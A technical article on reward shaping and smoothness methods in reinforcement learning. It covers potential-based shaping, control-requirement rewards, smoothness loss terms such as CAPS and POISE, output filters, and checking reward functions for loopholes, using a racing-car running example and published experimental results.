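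Whether to set the final potential to zero should depend on the critic's target. If the target includes the estimated return after the cut-off, that estimate already contains −Φ of the last state, which cancels the leftover term. Setting the potential to zero would then introduce an error of γΦ(s′). If the deadline is part of the task and the target includes no return after it, the final potential has to be zero.

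### Why survival rewards and input penalties are different

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies if the designer knows nothing about how the system responds to actions. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extended this result to designers who know something about the system, for example that a robot on a grid can move only to neighbouring squares. The result still holds if, wherever two next states are possible, the designer cannot rule out that the robot can choose between them.

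Guidance that does not come from a potential can still be harmless. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading the converse as a rule that all useful guidance must come from one. In a particular, known system, a bonus may be too small to change any decision, but the designer has to show this separately.

Jenner and colleagues compare potential-based rewards to a conservative force in physics, for which the work done depends only on the end points of a path. Likewise, if two cars start in the same state and reach the same state after the same number of steps, a potential-based term gives both the same discounted total, even if one steers steadily and the other abruptly. An input penalty or a rate penalty gives them different totals, so neither penalty can come from a potential over the car's position and motion.

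The survival reward comes closer. With γ = 0.99, a constant potential of −1,000 gives

0.99 · (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10

points at every step, exactly the racing car's survival reward. But the potential after a crash has to be zero, so the shaping reward for the crash step would be +1,000. The racing car receives no such payment. Its survival reward therefore equals harmless shaping plus a crash penalty of 1,000, which is why it changes the best policy just as a larger crash penalty would.

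The weights of these terms reflect the designer's preferences, such as how much steering a safer path is worth. They affect which policy is best, so they matter even with unlimited training time. A potential leaves the best policy unchanged even when the designer chooses it badly, although training may then never find that policy.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover how fast the system learns or how often it fails during training. Wiewiora explains how shaping helps in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by proving that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of future return include the potential. The proof applies to learners that keep a table of estimates, and Bahrpeyma cautions that it does not automatically extend to neural networks.

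A good potential is a good first guess at the return. If it equals the best achievable return from every state, the best return in the shaped task is zero everywhere, so the agent can find the best action by looking only one step ahead. On a grid where each move loses a point and succeeds only 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get a rough estimate of the steps still needed, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

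Estimating a robot's return is harder. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) learn the potential from recorded data. In one test, the recordings come from a Hopper with full sensors, but the new policy cannot observe the thigh joint's angle. SAC without guidance then reaches less than half its usual performance. A simple estimate of the return from such data is misleading because the recorded actions depended on information the new policy lacks. Juliani and colleagues use an upper bound instead, which consistently beat unshaped training and two other ways of learning the potential.

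Guidance matters less as the critic improves. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that once the critic has learned the shaped return exactly, its prediction errors match those of an exact critic without shaping, so the policy receives the same updates. Shaping might therefore help the racing car discover the turn while the critic's estimates are still wrong, but it cannot make a half-finished turn worth more.

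Some designers revise the potential during training. The theorem still holds if each shaping reward uses the old potential for the state the system leaves and the potential at the time of arrival for the state it enters, because the terms then still cancel. Algorithms that learn from stored experience can break this pairing. Bahrpeyma advises against combining an old departure value with a much later arrival value. Recomputing both values from the current potential is sound at any given moment, but the critic's target then changes whenever the potential does.

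### The grid experiments of 2026

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured these effects in 160 training runs with PPO. A simulated agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. A wall blocks the way in one task and a line of lava in the other, each with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode, and reaching the goal gives between 0.1 and 1 point, with more for a faster route. The policy has no memory, and its input covers only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 block of squares around the agent.

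They compared two potentials, both equal to −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance to the goal and the other uses the shortest path around the obstacles. A third reward gave a bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance and subtracted nothing for moving away, so it did not come from a potential. The table gives results for the lava task, with ten runs per entry. Success is the average over all of training, and early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.

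| Guidance | Success, 7×7 view | Success, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 44% | 23% | 19% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 79% | 29% | 43% |
| Bonus without a potential | 0% | not tested | 8% | not tested |

Shortest-path guidance helped because the unguided agents had an exploration problem. After the early deaths, they mostly failed by running out of time, and in 88% of those episodes they had not found the opening. The shortest path leads through that opening. Straight-line guidance gave no clear benefit in either view, and the straight line often leads into the lava. Guidance for a racing car would make the same mistake if it measured the distance to the next hallway through the inner corner.

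The gain over unguided agents was borderline significant with the wide view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the narrow one (p = 0.007). On the wall task, the unguided agents already succeeded about 90% of the time, which left little to improve. Both tasks are small, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried only one configuration of PPO.

**Positive cycles.** None of the 20 agents with the non-potential bonus learned either task. Nearly every test episode ended in a loop. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns the agent up to 0.118 points. Repeated for ever at γ = 0.99, this is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2 points, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. These agents also had the fewest early deaths, so a low crash rate during training can mean that the agent is collecting the bonus instead of pursuing the goal.

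A single bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate in this way. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, reports that such a bonus can still change which path is best. It also reports that with bonuses at every step, an agent can collect more reward by delaying the end of the episode.

**The terminal-state effect.** A step into lava raises the potential from a negative number to zero, so the shaping reward is positive. Under the straight-line potential, this reward is 0.5 points halfway to the goal, compared with at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over the whole episode, the agent gains nothing by dying, because the shaping total is the same whether it dies or reaches the goal. Early in training, however, the critic cannot yet predict the rewards lost by dying, so the immediate reward favours stepping into lava. This is consistent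 with early deaths more than doubling with the straight-line potential in both views and with the shortest-path potential in the narrow view.

The designer cannot fix this by giving bad endings a lower potential, since all terminal states must have the same potential. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes the same problem in an office task, where a robot receives about a point of shaping reward for breaking a decoration. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead lowered the potential of the squares next to the lava, which did not help. Lowering it increases the shaping reward for stepping from such a square into the lava.

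Adding a constant to the potential of all non-terminal states changes the immediate reward. If the potential is positive, entering a terminal state incurs a penalty. In the grid tasks, this also penalises the step into the goal. The racing car's only terminal states are crashes, so distance covered is a better potential than minus the distance remaining, even though both guide the car in the same direction.

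**The per-step term.** The shaping reward splits into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets measures progress. The other part depends only on the new state, and when the potential is negative, it adds a small reward at every step, even if the agent stands still. An agent that stays at its starting distance for all 324 steps collects 3.24 points from this second part before discounting, while a successful episode of 20 steps collects about 0.1. Discounting offsets this difference, but PPO learns from estimates over short stretches, and the software also rescales the rewards.

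The small reward for standing still seemed to explain a failure on the wall task. With the narrow view and shortest-path guidance, three of ten agents moved in loops and never learned the task, whereas all ten unguided agents learned it. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.5 to 2.8 points before discounting, more than the 2.1 points for reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then added 1 to the potential, which turns the small reward into a small penalty, but two of ten agents still failed. The per-step term alone therefore cannot be the cause, and they leave the question open. Perhaps a critic with such a narrow view cannot estimate a potential that depends on the whole map.

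### Building a settling time into the reward

Control engineers often specify how soon a system must reach its target (the settling time) and how far it may stray afterwards (the steady-state error). Potential-based shaping cannot add such requirements to a task. *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues, 2023) deliberately changes the best policy. It adds two terms to any bounded reward: a bonus for each step that ends inside a goal region around the target, and a penalty for leaving that region. The sizes of these terms ensure that every trajectory with a return above a certain threshold meets the requirements.

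Suppose the racing car should be back near the middle of the hallway within 20 steps and should not leave that region up to and including step 50. For simplicity, let there be no other reward, let γ be 0.99 and set the threshold at 100 points. To separate 20 steps from 21, the bonus b has to satisfy

100 · (1 − γ)/γ¹⁹ < b ≤ 100 · (1 − γ)/γ²⁰

which means between 1.2104 and 1.2226. With a bonus of 1.22, a car that enters on step 20 and stays for ever returns 100.8 points, while one that enters on step 21 returns 99.8. Their formula also gives a penalty of at least 34.8 points for leaving. With a penalty of 35, even a car that starts in the region and leaves it for a single step, at step 50, returns only 99.9.

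If such a trajectory exists, the policy with the highest return must meet the requirement. The proof needs only upper and lower limits on the existing reward, not a model of the dynamics. It assumes that the system is deterministic and applies to one starting state at a time. Whether any policy can exceed the threshold depends on the system. A return below the threshold does not show whether a trajectory meets the requirement, since some acceptable trajectories also score below it. Training may miss the best policy, but the designer can check the learned one by comparing its return with the threshold, or by using the critic's estimate if that is accurate enough to fall on the correct side.

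De Lellis and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that has to swing up and balance, and on a simulated lunar lander. Both had to settle in the region within 500 steps and stay there for 1,000. They trained five policies for each task, using a table of values for the pendulum and a neural network for the lander, and all ten met the requirement.

However, the pendulum's bonus was 15,200 and its penalty for leaving the region was 35 billion, while its ordinary reward never falls below about −16 points a step. The discount factor is again the cause, because at γ = 0.99 a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of its size. The pendulum's returns went down during training, because a policy that reaches the region more often also has more chances to leave it through a random exploratory action. The lander avoided this only because its training episodes ended on landing. De Lellis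 and colleagues acknowledge that such rare, huge rewards can hamper deep reinforcement learning, and they advise keeping both terms as small as the conditions allow. Shorter requirements, like the 50 steps in the example, are much easier to accommodate.

### Rewards from a verified model

Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a safety proof. A hybrid-system model combines discrete control decisions with continuous motion. Their example, adapted from train protection, permits a vehicle to choose its acceleration freely within limits until the distance to the next speed limit falls to

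S = (v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1) · (Aε²/2 + vε)

From then on the vehicle has to brake fully. Here v is the current speed, d the next speed limit, A and B the strongest acceleration and braking, and ε the time between decisions. In the test vehicle, A and B are 3 metres per second squared and ε is 0.1 seconds, so at 80 km/h it has to start braking about 66 metres before a 40 km/h limit.

A theorem prover turns the verified model into a formula that checks whether a chosen action obeys the model's rules. Qian and Mitsch convert this yes-or-no check into a numerical margin. An inequality such as "distance − S > 0" becomes the value of its left-hand side, "and" becomes the minimum of two values, and "or" becomes the maximum. They prove that an action obeys the model whenever its margin is positive and violates it whenever the margin is negative. In the main version, they include the margin in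 the reward only when it is negative, because rewarding large margins would make the vehicle overcautious.

The margin mixes metres with metres per second, so the designer still has to decide how much each kind of violation matters. Qian and Mitsch allow any rescaling that keeps the sign. Cubing penalizes large violations more heavily but shrinks any below 1. In one of their examples, they use a cube root for these smaller violations.

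They trained vehicles with SAC on a road with limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. The reward with the unscaled margin levelled off after 1,250 rounds of training, compared with 3,000 for a hand-written reward. The comparison is not quite fair, since the two used different learning rates. More importantly, some of the resulting policies still broke the speed limit when the next limit was lower than the current one.

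In a second set-up, under the model, the vehicle had to meet each limit only by the end of its zone. The policies with the unscaled margin met this requirement, as did those with a potential-based version that used the margin as the potential. The policies with a rescaled margin sped up towards the limit at the end of the 80 km/h zone and entered the 40 km/h zone too fast. The potential-based version used γ = 1 in its formula, but SAC discounts future rewards, so the terms do not cancel exactly. They leave a small reward for a larger margin, which may have helped.

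The proof therefore covers the formula behind the reward and any controller that obeys it at every step, but not the trained policy. For the remaining violations, Qian and Mitsch suggest a shield, a filter that uses the same formula to replace unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out.

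## Smoothing the policy by means other than the reward

A reward penalty affects the policy indirectly, because the critic first has to learn how each action changes future penalties, and the policy then follows the critic's prediction. But smoothness is a property of the policy's own outputs, which the training software can compute exactly. A designer can therefore smooth those outputs directly by adding a term to the policy's training loss, using a network that is smooth by design, or filtering the network's output.

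### A smoothness term in the training loss

In TD3, the critic's slope tells the policy in which direction to move each action. A rate penalty in the reward improves smoothness only if the critic has learned that slope well. Mysore and colleagues point to evidence that learned value estimates can be misleading enough to make a policy worse as training continues. Their method, CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), leaves the reward alone and changes what the policy maximises:

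J′ = J − λ_T · L_T − λ_S · L_S

L_T = ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖

L_S = ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

J is the usual objective, and π(s) is the policy's action in state s. The temporal term L_T is the distance between the actions for two consecutive states. The spatial term L_S is the distance between the actions for a state and for s̄ₜ, a copy of that state with Gaussian noise of the size expected from the sensors. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of each term. Most later methods square the distances.

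Penalizing abrupt actions in the policy's loss instead of the reward has some practical advantages. The return still measures only task performance, so runs with different penalty weights are directly comparable. The policy does not need to observe its previous action, because the loss compares two outputs of the current policy. Stored rewards also remain valid if the weight changes during training.

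The smoothness loss treats the visited states as fixed, so it cannot train a car to choose an approach that needs less steering later, as a reward penalty can. The right weight for the loss also depends on the scale of the reward. In TD3, multiplying every reward by ten makes the critic's slope about ten times steeper but does not change the smoothness gradient.

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a racing drone in 2020. Its predecessor, Neuroflight, had relied on a complicated reward to fly smoothly. With CAPS, the reward only had to cover tracking the pilot's commands and keeping a minimum thrust. The table gives results from real flights, with the roughness score in thousandths. PID is a conventional controller.

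| Controller | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (A) | Roughness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both terms) | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

The current fell by 79%, the source of the often-quoted figure of almost 80% less power. The drone followed commands less accurately, but still well enough to fly. All ten policies trained with CAPS were fit to fly, whereas most Neuroflight policies were not. With the temporal term alone, the score was about twenty times worse in flight than in simulation, which suggested that policies need the spatial term on real hardware.

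### What the roughness score measures

Nearly all studies in this field measure smoothness with the frequency-based score of Mysore and colleagues, in which lower is smoother. In the version that *POISE* (2026) uses, a sine wave of amplitude A that repeats every N steps scores A/N. For the racing car, a 1-degree tremor that repeats every four steps scores 0.25, the same as a 15-degree swing that repeats every 60 steps (six seconds), although the tremor is probably worse for the steering motor.

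The score is also zero for an action that flips between two values at every step, because the sum stops just short of that frequency. Jitter spread evenly over all frequencies scores twice as high in an episode four times as long, so a robot that falls early can look smoother than one that keeps walking. Papers scale the score differently. Plain TD3 on the Pendulum task scores 0.044 in the CAPS paper and 2.3 in a study from 2026. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even on the same task. One should always read a score together with the return.

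Kobayashi and Yamanaka instead use the average squared change between consecutive actions, which is easier to interpret and does register actions that flip at every step.

### Which actions should be similar

CAPS adds the same amount of noise in every direction, so it also suppresses differences between actions that the task may need. L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint), which Kobayashi introduced in 2022, compares actions only within the range of states that the system covers in one step. If a forward-facing lidar beam shortens by 24 centimetres between two scans, L2C2 varies that reading by up to 24 centimetres, but it hardly varies a sideways beam whose reading stays the same. L2C2 also smooths the critic's value estimates in the same way.

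The original version often had little effect. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found three causes and corrected them in 2026:

- L2C2 was meant to give more weight to nearby comparison points, and it measured distance by the largest of many random numbers. For a car with 41 beams, that number averages 0.98, so nearly every point counted as far away. The new version rescales the distance.
- The measure of how much two policies differ had an upper limit. Where the difference was largest, the measure levelled off and gave almost no gradient. The new version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no such limit.
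- Averaging over all data gave too little priority to the worst cases, although a Lipschitz constant is defined by the worst case. The new version emphasises them.

The redesign made control smoother in all six combinations of three tasks and two algorithms, with 20 training runs each, and the return rose in five of them. On Ant, a task in which a four-legged body has to run as fast as possible, stronger smoothing reduced the return.

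Grad-CAPS, from 2024, allows the action to change as long as it does so steadily. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, give its loss for three consecutive actions a₋, a and a₊ as

‖(a₊ − 2a + a₋) / (tanh(a₊ − a₋) + ε)‖²

where ε is a small constant. The numerator is zero for a steady sweep. If the action flips back and forth, a₊ equals a₋, the denominator shrinks to ε and the loss becomes enormous. The method needs two consecutive transitions, so the software has to store an extra state.

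Kwak and Hwang's method, ASAP, combines this loss with a new spatial term. They regard two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state, so they don't need to create artificial states. A second output of the policy network predicts the current action from the previous state, and the loss pulls the actual action towards this prediction. On six standard tasks, ASAP lowered the roughness score by an average of 43% with PPO and 28% with SAC, and on most tasks it was the smoothest of the methods compared. For a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, the position error also fell, from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. In another arm task, which involved lifting a cube, results varied more between training runs. Kwak and Hwang attribute this to smoothing limiting exploration.

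### The temporal term on its own

In October 2026, Ahn and colleagues showed that the temporal term of CAPS also has a spatial effect. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the term pulls the action in each towards the action in that next state, and so pulls the two actions towards each other.

The proof is short. Take all the states that can lead to a given next state, and let m be the average of their actions. The average squared difference between two of these actions, drawn at random, is twice their variance around m. The temporal loss equals that same variance plus the squared distance between m and the action in the next state. Averaged over all next states, this gives

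L_S ≤ 2 · L_T

where L_T is now the average squared change between consecutive actions, and L_S the average squared difference between actions in states that share a next state.

This does not prove spatial smoothness, because nearby states may not share a next state. Ahn and colleagues tested spatial smoothness by adding noise to the observations. With the temporal term alone, their policies were about as insensitive to noise as those of several methods with explicit spatial terms, except for a lunar lander trained with SAC.

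Their method, CATS, raises the weight linearly from zero over the whole of training. They compared it with five other smoothing methods on five tasks, using PPO and SAC with ten training runs each. It lowered the roughness score by 63% on average. On Ant with PPO the score fell from 1.46 to 0.13 while the return doubled. The gradual increase mattered most on Ant with SAC:

| Temporal term, Ant with SAC | Return | Roughness score |
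|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.29 |
| Full weight from the start | 2,572 | 0.29 |
| Half weight throughout | 3,129 | 0.53 |
| Rising from zero to full weight | 4,251 | 0.56 |

The comparison with other methods somewhat favours CATS, since Ahn and colleagues tuned it themselves but took the settings for most of the other methods from earlier work. In a separate test, which is less affected by this difference in tuning, they varied the strength of the temporal and the spatial term of CAPS and compared policies with equal roughness scores. The returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but the temporal term preserved much more of the return under strong smoothing.

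On a real robot arm, the policy had to stay within 10 centimetres of a target for a second. CATS succeeded for 72% of 36 targets, CAPS for 50% and plain PPO for 8%. In a second task, placing a cube, CATS succeeded in five of ten attempts, CAPS in six and PPO in four. Ten attempts are too few to rank the methods, but the results weaken the conclusion from the drone that hardware needs an explicit spatial term.

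### When smoothness and return conflict

A training step that makes the actions smoother can make them worse at the task. Ko, Goo and Hong (2026), in *DAMPER*, published in September, deal with this at every update. They compute two gradients separately: g_R for the usual policy loss and g_T for the temporal term. If the two point in partly opposite directions, they remove the opposing part of g_T:

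g̃_T = g_T − (g_R · g_T / ‖g_R‖²) · g_R

For example, let g_R be (1, 0) and g_T be (−0.6, 0.8). The first component of g_T would undo part of the progress on the task, so it is removed, leaving (0, 0.8). If the gradients do not conflict, g_T stays as it is.

The method also scales the smoothness gradient up towards the size of g_R, because a much smaller gradient would have almost no effect. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how far it is scaled. This makes the method less dependent on the scale of the rewards than it would be with a fixed weight.

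Ko and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step of this kind always improves the policy loss for a fixed critic. The critic is only an estimate, so the guarantee does not extend to the actual return. On Walker with TD3, for instance, the return fell from 4,596 to 4,275 as the roughness score fell from 1.94 to 0.35. The projection is still important, because without it the return on Hopper collapsed from 3,078 to 317, despite an excellent roughness score of 0.05.

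Ko and colleagues also trained policies with a plain temporal term at 20 fixed weights from 0.05 to 1. On Hopper, a weight of 0.8 gave a smoother policy and a higher return than CAPS, L2C2, ASAP and the critic-based method PAVE. The CAPS baseline used a temporal weight of only 0.1 on Hopper, so part of the apparent progress since CAPS may come from choosing a better weight.

### Smoothing the critic

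Even a policy that follows its critic will oscillate if the action with the highest critic value keeps jumping. *POISE*, from November 2026, therefore changes how the critic learns and leaves the policy update unchanged.

With a single control input, the idea needs only two numbers. Let B be the curvature of the critic's estimate around its preferred action, so that a large B means a sharp peak. Let u be the change in the estimate's slope at that action when the system moves to the next state. To a good approximation, the preferred action then moves by

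u / B

and keeping the old action instead would lose

u² / (2B)

of the estimated return. With u = 1 and B = 10, the preferred action moves by 0.1, and keeping the old one costs 0.05 points. With B = 0.1, it would move by 10. A flat peak therefore lets a slight change in slope cause a violent change in action. The racing car is prone to this in the middle of a hallway, where its flat survival reward gives the critic almost no curvature.

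PAVE, the predecessor of *POISE*, penalises changes in slope and a lack of curvature separately. *POISE* combines the two in a single penalty, u²/B, with safeguards for places where the critic has no peak. With TD3, *POISE* lowered the roughness score by an average factor of 5.9 over six tasks, compared with 2.2 for PAVE. Its return rose by 14% on Ant and fell by 11% on Hopper. With SAC, *POISE* lowered roughness by a factor of 2.3. SAC policies are already smoother and follow a single preferred action less closely.

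These results use penalty weights chosen separately for each task, based on the same training runs and tests that produced the final scores. A single rule for setting the weight, chosen using other runs, smoothed the policy just as strongly but cut the return on Hopper by 26%. Each training update takes about three to six times as long as in plain TD3, but the finished policy runs no slower.

*POISE* and *DAMPER* do not compare their methods with each other, but both follow PAVE's protocol, with five training runs per task. The table shows their TD3 results as return / roughness score.

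| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 3,604 / 3.06 | 4,596 / 1.94 | 4,749 / 2.04 |
| CAPS | 2,928 / 1.73 | 5,032 / 1.87 | 5,370 / 2.06 |
| L2C2, original version | 2,807 / 2.43 | 4,960 / 1.71 | 4,078 / 1.97 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3,371 / 1.29 | 5,046 / 1.41 | 4,201 / 1.71 |
| ASAP | 2,581 / 1.87 | 4,880 / 1.62 | 4,925 / 2.04 |
| PAVE | 3,328 / 1.02 | 4,996 / 1.99 | 5,064 / 1.87 |
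| Temporal term, weight tuned per task | 3,338 / 0.71 | 4,293 / 0.67 | 5,486 / 1.57 |
| DAMPER | 3,078 / 0.24 | 4,275 / 0.35 | 5,281 / 1.26 |
| POISE (separate runs) | 3,208 / 0.56 | 4,503 / 0.36 | 5,559 / 0.73 |

Small differences in return mean little here, because returns often varied by several hundred points or more between training runs. The differences in roughness between the last three rows and the rest are mostly much larger than the variation between runs.

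### Networks built to be smooth

Architectural methods limit the policy's Lipschitz constant through the structure of the network. The simplest is spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input. With common activation functions, normalising every layer caps the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, but normalising only the last layer leaves the earlier layers free to amplify differences between inputs.

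LipsNet (2023) computes

y = K(x) · f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

where f is an ordinary network, ∇f(x) its sensitivity to the input x, and K(x) a learned limit. Dividing by the sensitivity evens out the response, and K(x) can allow sharper reactions where the task needs them. The price is that the controller has to compute the sensitivity at every step while it runs. The later LipsNet++ moves this cost to training and adds a filter that works on the frequencies in the input. SmODE (2025) uses differential equations to smooth the signals inside the network.

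Spectral normalisation has an advantage for a controller that must pass verification because the finished network is an ordinary one with rescaled weights. LipsNet contains its own derivative, and a network that carries values from one step to the next adds variables that the verification software must track.

*Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison of architectures with loss terms. It trained seven kinds of smooth policy with PPO on eight tasks, with nine runs each, and recommended L2C2, either alone or combined with LipsNet. The combination was on average 26.8% smoother than plain PPO, and its return was at most 2.8% lower. However, these figures exclude two tasks with very variable results. On one of them, the lunar lander, the combination scored −281, compared with 170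 for plain PPO.

Christmann and colleagues also ran the policies on a real four-legged robot. The methods differed less there because every policy had been trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulated masses, friction and sensor noise. This alone made the policies considerably smoother. A designer who plans to randomise the simulator anyway should do that first and then check how much more smoothing is needed.

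### When smoothing lowers the return

Smoothing often doesn't lower the return, and sometimes it raises it. On Walker, all five older methods in the TD3 table scored higher than plain TD3. But every method in the table lowered the return on Hopper. Kwak and Hwang, who saw a smaller drop on Hopper with PPO, suspect that hopping needs rapid changes of action at certain moments. The racing car also needs a rapid change of action when it starts to turn.

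The timing of smoothing matters as well as its strength. Christmann and colleagues suspect that their lunar landers settled on smooth behaviour before they had learned to land. An input penalty causes the same problem when rewards are sparse, and increasing the weight during training helps in both cases.

In the worst case, the policy is smooth because it does nothing useful. In a task where a simulated hand must rotate a cube, spectral normalisation of the last layer reduced the roughness score from 1.82 with plain PPO to 0.09, but it also reduced the return from 5,025 to 166.

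### Loss terms compared with reward penalties

These studies provide little evidence on whether a loss term is better than a well-chosen rate penalty, because most of them omit such penalties. Christmann and colleagues excluded them, arguing that they change the task and are hard to tune. Ahn and colleagues removed them from the robot-arm experiments to isolate the effect of the loss term.

Drone experiments come closest to a direct test, since Neuroflight sought smoothness through the reward and CAPS through the loss. CAPS produced far smoother control and trained more reliably. But the two rewards differed in several ways, and the comparison used a single Neuroflight policy, the best its developers had, so it shows only that CAPS beat one elaborate reward. A simple rate penalty can also work on real hardware, as it did on Chen and colleagues' drone.

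The two approaches also work together. Kobayashi and Yamanaka criticize smoothness terms in rewards, but they kept the standard ones when they trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Adding their loss term reduced joint speeds, torques and mechanical work, while the robot followed speed commands about as well as before. It also kept the robot upright under sudden sideways commands at twice the usual speed, which made the robot fall when it was trained with the reward terms alone.

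### Output filters and their delay

A filter needs no change to training at all. The most common kind, a low-pass filter, lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. Its simplest form is the exponential moving average

yₜ = αuₜ + (1 − α)yₜ₋₁

where u is the policy's output, y the command that the motor receives, and α a number between 0 and 1. An output that flips between 1 and −1 at every step comes out with an amplitude of α/(2 − α). A steadily changing output comes out late, by (1 − α)/α steps.

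Suppose the racing car starts a full-lock turn 2.4 metres from the far wall, at top speed.

| α | Remaining tremor | Delay | Closest distance to the far wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 100% | none | 72 cm |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.1 s, or 24 cm of travel | 49 cm |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.4 s, or 96 cm of travel | hits the wall |

A policy trained without the filter has not learned to allow for the delay, so it starts to turn too late. It may also overcorrect, because the car responds late to its commands. Christmann and colleagues note that the policy's raw output can then oscillate more than before. In a simple tracking task, Mysore and colleagues found that two kinds of filter caused slight overshoot and a third made a well-trained policy lose control completely. The low-pass filter that Chen and colleagues tried on their drone also failed.

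In the *POISE* experiments, when observations arrived one step late, the comparison methods lost 31% to 57% of their return on Hopper and 11% to 43% on Walker. The smoother policies trained with *POISE* lost nothing on Hopper and 24% on Walker.

Including the filter in the simulator during training lets the policy learn to act earlier. But the filter has memory, so the policy has to observe the filter's state, which for the moving average is the previous command. Mysore and colleagues report that training can fail entirely without this information. With it, they succeeded only on simple tasks and not on the drone. Filters are still common in robotics and often work well, especially where the control frequency is much higher than the task requires, because a delay of one step is then short (a hundredth of a second at 100 decisions a second).

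### Choosing a method

A rate penalty is the natural choice when changes in the input cause harm, such as motor wear, that the designer wants to weigh against task performance. It takes future harm into account, works with any algorithm and needs no change to the training code. The designer has to tune its weight against the other reward terms.

If the reward already describes the task well and the only problem is that the policy shakes, it is better to try a loss term first. A single squared temporal term, with a weight that rises from zero, takes a few lines of code. Ahn and colleagues measured an increase of about 20% in training time with it. The designer should try several final weights and plot the return against the roughness score, since the default weights in published code may be far too low. If the return falls before the control is smooth enough, the projection of Ko and colleagues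 is a reasonable next step. Smoothing the critic suits TD3 and systems with few control inputs, but the benefits of *POISE* have so far been shown only in simulation.

For the racing car, a temporal term would also apply in the turns, where the original reward does not penalise steering. But it acts mainly on scans like those the car meets in training, while verification covers every scan the model allows. If the policy still reacts sharply to small differences between scans, a spatial term such as the redesigned L2C2 addresses that directly. A designer who needs a guaranteed limit on the Lipschitz constant and can accept a loss of performance can apply spectral normalisation to all layers.

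A filter makes sense when the unwanted oscillation is much faster than any movement the task needs. It should be included in the simulator from the start of training and in the model that the designer verifies. The racing car makes only ten decisions a second, so a filter could do little to smooth its actions without also slowing the movements it needs.

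## Testing a reward function for loopholes

A smoothness term or a filter makes a controller gentler, but it does not correct a reward function that favours the wrong behaviour. Designers can find many such faults on paper before training, but some appear only when they examine a trained policy.

### Ranking a few trajectories by hand

The designer writes down a few trajectories, ranks them by preference and computes the return of each. If ranking them by return gives a different order, the reward function is wrong, regardless of the training algorithm.

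Suppose the racing car's policy also controls the throttle, and an episode lasts 100 steps, long enough to drive 24 metres at top speed. The table ranks five drives as most designers would. The weaving car always keeps its wheel turned 10 degrees left or right, so the input penalty subtracts 5 points a step. The first reward is the original, which gives 10 points for each step survived. The second replaces these points with a progress reward, worth 10 points a step at top speed and nothing at a standstill. The third also raises the crash penalty from 100 to 1,000. The returns are undiscounted and ignore the small amount of progress lost by weaving.

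| Drive | Survival reward | Progress reward | Progress reward, larger crash penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driving | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weaving, no crash | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Standing still | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash on step 90 | 790 | 790 | −110 |
| Crash on step 20 | 90 | 90 | −810 |

With the survival reward, parking earns as much as good driving. Less obviously, hitting a wall on step 90 earns 290 points more than weaving safely to the end. The progress reward makes parking unattractive, but it gives even the car that crashes on step 20 a higher score than one that never moves. Only the third reward ranks these behaviors as the designer intended.

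Training maximises the discounted return, which can change the ranking again. At γ = 0.99, the third reward gives the late crash 182 points and standing still 0, because a penalty 89 steps away is discounted to 41% of its size. The crash penalty would have to exceed about 1,450 for standing still to score higher. The designer should repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training and include a crash near the end of the episode.

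Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

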